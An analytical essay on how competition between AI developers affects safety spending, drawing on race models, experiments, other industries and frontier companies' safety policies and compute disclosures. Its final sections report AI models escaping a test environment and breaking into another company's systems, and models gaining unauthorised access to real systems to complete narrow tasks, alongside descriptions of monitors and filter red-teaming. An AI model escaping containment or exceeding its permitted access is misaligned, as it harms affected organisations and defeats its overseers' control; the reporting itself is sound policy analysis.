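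### Cheaper compute and better safety tools

Productivity gains often reach AI companies as cheaper compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the price of compute in a model where developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety spending affects the chance of a disaster, and performance determines how well a developer competes.

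When compute gets cheaper, a developer can buy more of it for both performance and safety, so the result depends partly on how well each responds to extra compute. Suppose the price halves and the developer doubles the compute it uses for each. If performance doubles but safety work has square-root returns, protection rises by only 41%. That may not be enough if a model twice as capable is twice as dangerous. If safety work responds better than performance does, the same price cut makes the developer safer. It is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth, because performance is much easier to measure than protection against rare disasters.

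Better safety technology might also encourage developers to take more risks, as better brakes might encourage drivers to go faster. In the race between A and B, this depends on what the technology does. Suppose a new tool halves the speed a team loses for any given level of safety, for example by running a week's tests in half the time. A can then be completely safe and still win, and the risk falls from 40% to zero.

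Now suppose the tool instead halves the chance of a disaster at every level of precaution, as a better emergency shutdown system might. If A kept its safety at 0.6, the risk would fall from 40% to 20%. But carelessness is now less dangerous, so B does better by cutting its safety further, to zero. To stay ahead, A has to cut its own to 0.3. The risk therefore falls only to 35%, which means competition cancels three-quarters of the improvement.

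Stafford, Trager and Dafoe have also modelled risky technology races. According to Emery and colleagues, their model treats safety and research progress as complements, so progress in one makes investment in the other more worthwhile. In this model, a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A wider gap always lowers the risk in the race between A and B, so giving the leader more resources is a less reliable way to reduce risk than that example suggests.

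### Taking compute from customers or from research

AI companies also use compute to serve customers, so they can do more safety work without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Gan's model starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers reaches that end point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate. Gan also reports results for a 25% chance.

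The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right] e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the model's capability and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. The term $h$ is the monthly danger of having so capable a model in use, $k$ is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

$$\frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

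where $s$ is the share of compute spent on safety. Half the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has square-root returns. Tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 37%.

Safety learning depends on the share of compute a company gives it, not the amount. If a company got more compute and divided it in the same proportions as before, its research would speed up but its safety learning would not, leaving less time to prepare for each stronger model. In Gan's baseline, this would make a catastrophe more likely.

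Moving compute from research to safety delays new models, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up but also means living longer with each dangerous model. Taking the compute from customers instead causes no such delay. In the baseline, the delay does more good than harm, and a unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers. But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need once the period ends.

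Which source would mean losing fewer services therefore depends on how much of that compute customers can use afterwards, and on how much compute research uses to begin with. Customers should give up some of their share now if they will later receive more than 63.5% of all compute, and research should contribute too if they will receive less. According to one frontier company's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, taking compute from research would mean losing fewer services, however much compute customers could use later.

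If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, that allows a constant safety share of about 15%. Doing more of the safety work early is more effective, because the knowledge gained makes every later model safer. The chance of a catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case.

These figures describe one regulated company that faces a deadline instead of a rival, so they show what safety compute could achieve if a regulator required it. Gan's model of competing companies, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a similar result for a rule on safety spending alone. If three racing companies must each spend 25% of their compute on safety, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they agree on a common pace instead, it falls to 4.1%. The gap is large partly because a 25% safety share speeds up learning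 by about 60%, while the common pace gives the companies almost four times as long to learn. If safety research responded better to compute than Gan assumes, a rule on spending would reduce the risk more.

### People in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people choose between speed and safety in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

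Winners, but not losers, could then lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the fraction of their moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results did not support either prediction the researchers had registered in advance. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

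The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players play safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move against such a rival wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing everything even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player can expect about 99 points, only slightly less than the 103 expected when the maximum risk is 60%.

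The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 people from 172 pairs. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just made one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe move, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after the main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

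Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have played more safely alone. It also didn't vary how much money players had. The result is useful mainly because it suggests that one company's carelessness can spread to another, as in the race between A and B. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with the same game, found that leading language models used more extreme strategies than people did.

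### How far the assumptions hold

Nearly all these models assume that safety and speed compete for the same resources. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that people often call safety an "alignment tax", because it uses computing power and time that could speed up development. The assumption is realistic for chips. Anthropic's stock market filing, which Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research, customers and other uses. The assumption is less realistic for money, since leading companies have raised enormous sums from investors. A company with plenty of cash but too few chips can hire more safety researchers without slowing down, but it can't give them more compute without taking it from something else. Extra money should therefore help most with safety work that needs people more than chips.

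The models also mostly assume that safety work doesn't improve the product. This is more reasonable for safety margins, but it is wrong for work that improves product quality, such as stopping AI systems from making things up. A company will pay for such work even in a close race, and more readily if it has more to spend. But work that makes an AI system more useful can also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Gan finds that committing to a safety rule before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability.

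*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience. A company that expects to learn a lot this way may use extra resources to prepare for a later release.

In the example with two, three and six firms, the effect of extra resources changes sign only because everyone suffers the catastrophe. If it hurt only the firm that caused it, a firm could stay safe by dropping out, and none would race for something with a negative expected value. Extra resources would then lower the risk however many firms were racing, so there would be no critical number. A shared catastrophe can also give rivals a reason to hold back together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each of two firms would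 rather stop, but only if the other does.

Real accidents vary in who they hurt. A leak of customers' data mainly damages the company responsible and may help its rivals, so a richer company has good reason to spend more on preventing one. If a company lost control of a powerful model, its rivals might suffer as much as it did. In that case, extra resources could make the race more dangerous if there were many competitors. A company could therefore become more careful about ordinary accidents and less careful about catastrophes as its budget grew.

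## Competition and safety in other industries

Studies of workplaces, airlines, vehicle testing and science find that safety or quality suffers when firms are short of money or have close rivals. But when American nuclear plants and airlines faced more competition, researchers found no sign that they became less safe.

A shortage of money and close competition are different pressures, though they can occur together. A firm short of money may put off repairs even if it has no competitors, and a rich firm may skip tests because a competitor is about to beat it to market.

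### When money runs short

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched American injury records for 2002–2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. They compared each workplace with itself over time and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the parent company's debt relative to its assets was followed by about 5.6% more injuries the next year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so accidents probably didn't cause the debt.

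Companies in debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash companies had. In 2004, the United States let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, some companies happened to have a lot of debt due. Oil prices also rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more to spend on their other businesses.

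In all three cases, injuries fell when cash rose, or rose when cash fell, relative to similar workplaces the event had not affected. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow cuts injuries by 8–12%. Each comparison is weak on its own. The oil test relies on only 19 companies, and injury trends already differed between the two groups in the credit test. But unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced the same pattern three times.

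Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to prove. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury costs a company about $100,000, so a company short of cash may cut safety work that would have paid for itself. However, they did not measure competition, so their results are only evidence about how a shortage of cash affects safety.

Airlines show a similar pattern. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely that the result just reflects some airlines having managers who are better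 at both profit and safety. The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest.

More money doesn't always mean more safety, though. In Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were least likely when an airline's profits were far above or far below its target. The public health blog The Pump Handle reports a similar finding by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel. Companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them completely.

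A likely reason is that skipping a repair can help a company meet a target it would have narrowly missed, but can't make up for a very bad year. If so, a small shortfall can be more dangerous than a large one, much as the leader in a race has most reason to cut corners when a rival is close behind.

### When rivals are close

In New York State, private garages carry out most emissions tests. The state fixes the price, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test sites from 2007 to 2010. Each extra site within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, slightly more than one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

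Several details suggest that competition for customers caused this. Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other sites were nearby. New sites, which had to win customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones. The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, and the rules made this easier with cars from before the 2001 model year. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate for those cars by 0.25 points, but had almost no effect for newer cars.

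The garages gave customers what they wanted, while other people breathed the pollution. Car manufacturers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports research linking fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by carmakers.

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first, because the first team gets most of the credit. They deposit the structures in a public database, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points (about 60%) more likely to end up in a race between teams than projects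 at the 10th. Teams finished the more promising projects more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Promising proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and which published only about a fifth of their structures. In these groups, quality also fell as a protein's promise rose, but only about 40% as steeply. If this smaller decline reflects difficulty, competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who read that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

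Structures that ended up in a race were not noticeably worse than others of similar complexity, which fits less well with the main result. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that whether a race actually occurred is a poor measure of that fear. This is plausible in a secretive field, but it means the main result relies on a protein's promise as an indirect measure of competition.

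Lack of money is unlikely to explain the result, because the same senior scientist's work was worse on more promising projects. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at about $120,000 per structure, have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

### Boeing and Airbus

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane's new, larger engines made it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. A fault in a single sensor could trigger this software, and Boeing had not told pilots about the software.

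The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, secretive management and weak government oversight. It also finds "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

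This case is weaker evidence about competition than the statistical studies, because investigators picked it after a disaster and had nothing to compare it with. Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable failure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, although they drew on about 600,000 pages of records.

The case is more useful as evidence of what fails to prevent an accident. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020), but the prospect of such a loss did not make the company careful enough. Regulation did not stop the accidents either. Boeing employees did some of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety approval work. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers also overruled their own experts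 at Boeing's request. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the plane's approval had complied with the rules.

### Nuclear plants and airlines after deregulation

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that utilities had kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants generated more electricity.

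Hausman explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour would earn $960,000 a day. During a shutdown it would earn nothing, but most of its costs would continue. If better maintenance prevented a ten-day shutdown, it would save the owner almost $10 million in sales. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs has less to gain from preventing shutdowns.

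The improvement itself is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors, they found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The most cautious conclusion is that these data show no decline in safety.

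Emergency shutdowns also lose plants money in a competitive market, so their frequency may be a poor measure of protection against a rare disaster. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, deregulation brought a push to raise plants' power and extend their lives, changes that the OECD warned can reduce safety margins without breaking any rule.

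The American government began lifting its controls on airline fares and routes in 1978, but the FAA continued to regulate safety. Rose explains in one paper that airlines had previously competed on service because they couldn't compete on price. People worried that quality would suffer after deregulation, but in another paper Rose found no increase in accident risk.

That doesn't contradict the link between profits and accidents. The accident rate was falling by about 7% a year over the whole period. If deregulation had cut operating margins by three percentage points, Rose's main estimate implies that accidents would have risen by about 3%, less than half of one year's normal improvement. Competition could therefore have made airlines slightly less safe than they would otherwise have been, without anyone noticing.

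There is also some direct evidence that competition improves safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarises a study in which firms under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that these firms would have had more injuries if the pressure had mainly left them short of money.

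### Four conditions

Four differences may explain why competition did harm in some cases and little visible harm in others.

| | Can buyers see safety or quality? | Do failures hurt the firm? | Does a regulator set a floor? | Does safe operation raise output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emissions tests** | They see the result and want a pass | Rarely | Yes, but garages can evade it | No |
| **Protein structures** | Largely, from the database's scores | Little | No | No, checks take time |
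| **737 MAX** | Not before the crashes | Yes, but late | Yes, but oversight was weak | Not during development |
| **Airlines after 1978** | Only partly | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a damaged plane can't fly |
| **Nuclear plants** | Hardly | Yes, often at once | Yes | Yes |

The visibility of safety or quality seems to matter less than one might expect. Nuclear plants did not become measurably less safe under competition, even though households can't tell which reactor their electricity came from. Scientists rushed the most promising protein structures, whose quality anyone can look up, because the first team got the credit. Visibility helps only if buyers reward safety more than speed or leniency.

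The timing of losses seems to matter more. An emergency shutdown costs a plant money that day, but Boeing's losses came years after the design decisions that led to them. Nuclear companies also have reason to worry about one another's mistakes. A researcher quoted by edie warned that a single serious accident would be disastrous for the whole industry.

The evidence about regulators' minimum standards is better, because the emissions study compares stricter and looser rules within one industry. Competition had almost no effect on cars that were harder to pass fraudulently. Rose similarly suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, which could explain why their profits had no clear effect on accidents. But a stricter limit is not enough if the same people can still manipulate the test. In Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, over half of the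 cars newly at risk of failing an emissions test passed immediately after the standard tightened.

No study tests all four conditions together, and these industries differ in many other ways. Nuclear plants have both a strong regulator and a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, so we can't tell from their record whether either alone would be enough.

### How frontier AI compares

Buyers of AI models can't easily tell how well a developer has prepared for rare disasters, and some may want less caution, like the drivers who wanted their cars to pass emissions tests. If one company's model refuses a risky request and another's accepts it, a customer who won't bear the harm has a reason to switch. In this respect, AI resembles emissions testing more than aviation, where passengers share the danger.

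An AI company quickly loses business after some accidents, but if a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on outsiders. Companies may underestimate a danger that would hurt them too, such as losing control of a powerful model, because they have never experienced it. The 737 MAX case suggests that managers may put an immediate deadline ahead of avoiding even an enormous possible loss.

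Safety regulation is weaker for AI than for aeroplanes or reactors. In the United States, developers don't need federal approval to release a frontier model, and they do much of the safety testing themselves. They therefore have even more discretion than Boeing had, although outside evaluators also examine some models. If a rule let companies judge their own results, the outcome could resemble that of emissions testing, with more models passing but little real improvement in safety.

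Whether safety work raises output depends on when it happens. Once a model is in use, an AI company is somewhat like a nuclear plant, because it loses sales if a fault forces it to withdraw the model. Competition should then encourage reliability. But extra testing before release delays sales, and a rival may use the time to get ahead.

Structural biology is the best comparison for deciding when to release a model. In both cases, being early brings a large reward, checking takes time, and the people doing the work largely decide when it is ready. Nuclear power is a better comparison for keeping a released model running reliably.

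We can't apply the size of Hill and Stein's effect to AI, because the two fields differ in both the incentive to avoid poor work and the harm it can do. An AI company can lose customers and face lawsuits over a bad release, while a scientist loses little from a mediocre protein structure. But a bad release can also cause a catastrophe that can't be undone, whereas another laboratory can usually redo a poor structure.

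The comparison also suggests that lack of money is not the main problem at present. A laboratory with twice the budget would still fear coming second, and AI companies that have raised billions of dollars may too. Money could become the main problem if demand fell and compute commitments left the companies less to spend on everything else. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that safety work would then be at risk even if no rival were close.

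## Voluntary safety measures at AI companies

Frontier AI companies publish very little about how much they spend on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is a partial exception. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and that research led by AI took about 12%.

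### What the 6% leaves out

The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Research accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and customer compute. If the split was similar in July, safety used between 3% and 4% of the total, somewhat less than the 5% in Gan's baseline.

The 6% figure also leaves out staff. Anthropic said that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A researcher who looks for signs of deception in a model's answers may earn a large salary and use few chips. The figure also doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety researchers had all the chips they could use or had to wait for them.

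The line between safety and other research is also unclear. For example, training a model to follow instructions can prevent accidents and also make the model easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to classify compute in case governments or companies want to limit research that makes AI more capable. They prefer to count doubtful cases as capability research, whereas a company that reports its own safety share has a reason to count them as safety. If half of the compute behind Anthropic's 6% also went into work that customers would pay for, the safety margin in the strict sense would be 3%.

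Anthropic's spending on safety has probably risen. In the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. If 60% of that pays for research and 6% of the research compute goes to safety, it spends about $1.4 billion a year on safety compute. It spent $4.1 billion on all research compute in 2025, so its safety spending has fallen only if safety took more than a third of that, which seems unlikely.

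We can't tell whether the safety share has risen or fallen, because we have a figure for only one week. A single large training run could lower the share for a while without anyone doing less safety work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports, which would show how the share changes over time.

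The number of safety papers a company publishes is a poor measure of its safety spending. A paper that took a week on one computer counts as much as one that took a year and thousands of chips. Secrecy can also distort safety's share of published papers. Suppose a company publishes 10 papers on safety and 90 on making models more capable, then starts keeping 70 of the 90 secret so that rivals can't copy them. Safety's share rises from a tenth to a third, although the company's research hasn't changed.

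Anthropic's other figures suggest that the need for safety work is growing fast. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by a Claude model. One monitoring system checks AI agents' actions before they are carried out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. If the work that needs overseeing has grown more than twentyfold in six months, a company could double its safety spending and still fall behind, unless automated monitoring improves as quickly.

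### OpenAI's pledge and its monitoring costs

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, for research into controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that much compute and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

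Leike's complaint fits the claim that rivalry reduces safety, since OpenAI competes mainly through its products. But a company without rivals might also prefer products to research with no immediate use. Internal conflict is another possible reason, because Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023.

The pledge also covered a fixed amount of compute, and a company can keep such a pledge while the share of its compute that goes to safety shrinks. By OpenAI's own figures, which measure compute in electrical power, its capacity grew 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant chips already in use, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of the company's compute two years later.

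On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter safeguards for its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing power for running models) of the work it covers, with large differences between tasks. The monitoring system covers testing and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) whenever models at the level of OpenAI's Sol or above use tools. OpenAI wants the system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

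The 20% overhead is a share of the compute used by the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work took 30 of every 100 units of research compute, monitoring it would take another 6. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says it won't bill customers for the cost. Some of this spending is probably ordinary commercial prudence, since a company whose models break into other firms' computers can expect lawsuits and lost business.

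### How much spending the risk could justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) bases his estimate of adequate spending on what people would pay to avoid the danger. American estimates value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of output per head. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of output during Covid-19 to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

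Jones stresses that the right amount depends on how well the spending works, and the $5,000 figure applies only if the spending removes the whole risk. If it removed only a hundredth of a 1% risk, it would be worth $50 a year to each American, or about $17 billion a year in total. That is still about 12 times the estimate above for Anthropic's safety compute.

The comparison is loose because it leaves out salaries, other companies and governments, and because nobody knows whether another billion dollars would remove even that much risk. But it suggests why a company could choose to spend far less on safety than society would want. Anthropic pays for its safety work, while most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people.

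### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Companies can also commit to what they will do when their models become dangerous. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of model ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

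The policy led Anthropic to activate stricter protections in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, even though the company wasn't sure its models had reached the level that required them. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Anthropic said that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but the change is bound to look suspicious because it came shortly before Anthropic had to meet the standard.

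Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

Anthropic explains this in the policy as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This supports the claim that voluntary measures can't withstand competition, because the company itself cites competition as its reason for weakening a commitment. But Anthropic also says the situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted out of fear of careless rivals, although none had pulled ahead.

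Anthropic (2026) gave three related reasons for the rewrite. First, the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show that they would help someone make a weapon, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Second, the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth over regulation. Third, some safeguards might be impossible for a single company. The research organisation RAND considers protection against top-priority theft attempts by the most capable states "currently not possible".

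Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop until it could meet the safeguard requirement, and it could have lost its place at the frontier. A company with no rivals would be just as unable to meet an impossible requirement, but by stopping it would lose only time and some revenue. Rivalry therefore probably did much to make the old promise too damaging to keep, even if unclear tests and politics also contributed.

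The 2024 version of Anthropic's commitment already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to regulate. The recent change was therefore smaller than Anthropic suggests when it now describes the old commitment as independent of what other developers did.

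Anthropic has both strengthened and weakened its safety commitments since February. In April, it gave the trust that helps choose its board the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed the promised audience for the complete reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive.

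Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it doesn't promise to meet. One was to find ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all participants in its public reward scheme combined. It met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A non-binding goal can therefore be useful, although Anthropic chose this one, was moderately confident of meeting it and judged the result itself.

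### Commitments that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the current policy ties some of Anthropic's commitments to what its competitors do. The commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
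| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row describes the most dangerous situation in many race models, because a company with a careless rival close behind has the strongest reason to cut back on safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. It also requires explicit approval from its board and the trust if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. This requirement makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse for going ahead, but still allows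 it.

These conditions became more relevant in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic concluded, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The threshold is also hard for outsiders to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

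Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to slow down. The requirement applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has the risk under control. The first is hard to imagine with OpenAI so close, and the second would require rivals to reveal a great deal about their safeguards.

OpenAI added a similar exception to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

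The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one company sells a model that helps criminals, a second such model adds less danger than the first. Each company that follows can correctly argue that its adjustment makes little difference, and the industry can end up with weaker safeguards than most companies wanted. The promise to announce any adjustment is more useful, because it would let outsiders see when competition had weakened a safeguard.

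### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release while strengthening its research systems and testing them against attack. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to test its safeguards. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

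Two events led to the pause. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level for hacking.

OpenAI paused despite commercial pressure not to, which is evidence against the claim that voluntary measures can't withstand competition. 刘 cites reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second quarter, when revenue grew by 18% and the operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic was earning much more and said that it didn't need to slow down.

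The Hugging Face incident helps explain the timing, but incidents don't always lead to a pause. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and the British government's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and models willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic changed its practices but did not pause. One difference is that OpenAI also had a test result close to a limit it had set in advance. The written limit may have made it harder for anyone at OpenAI to argue for carrying on.

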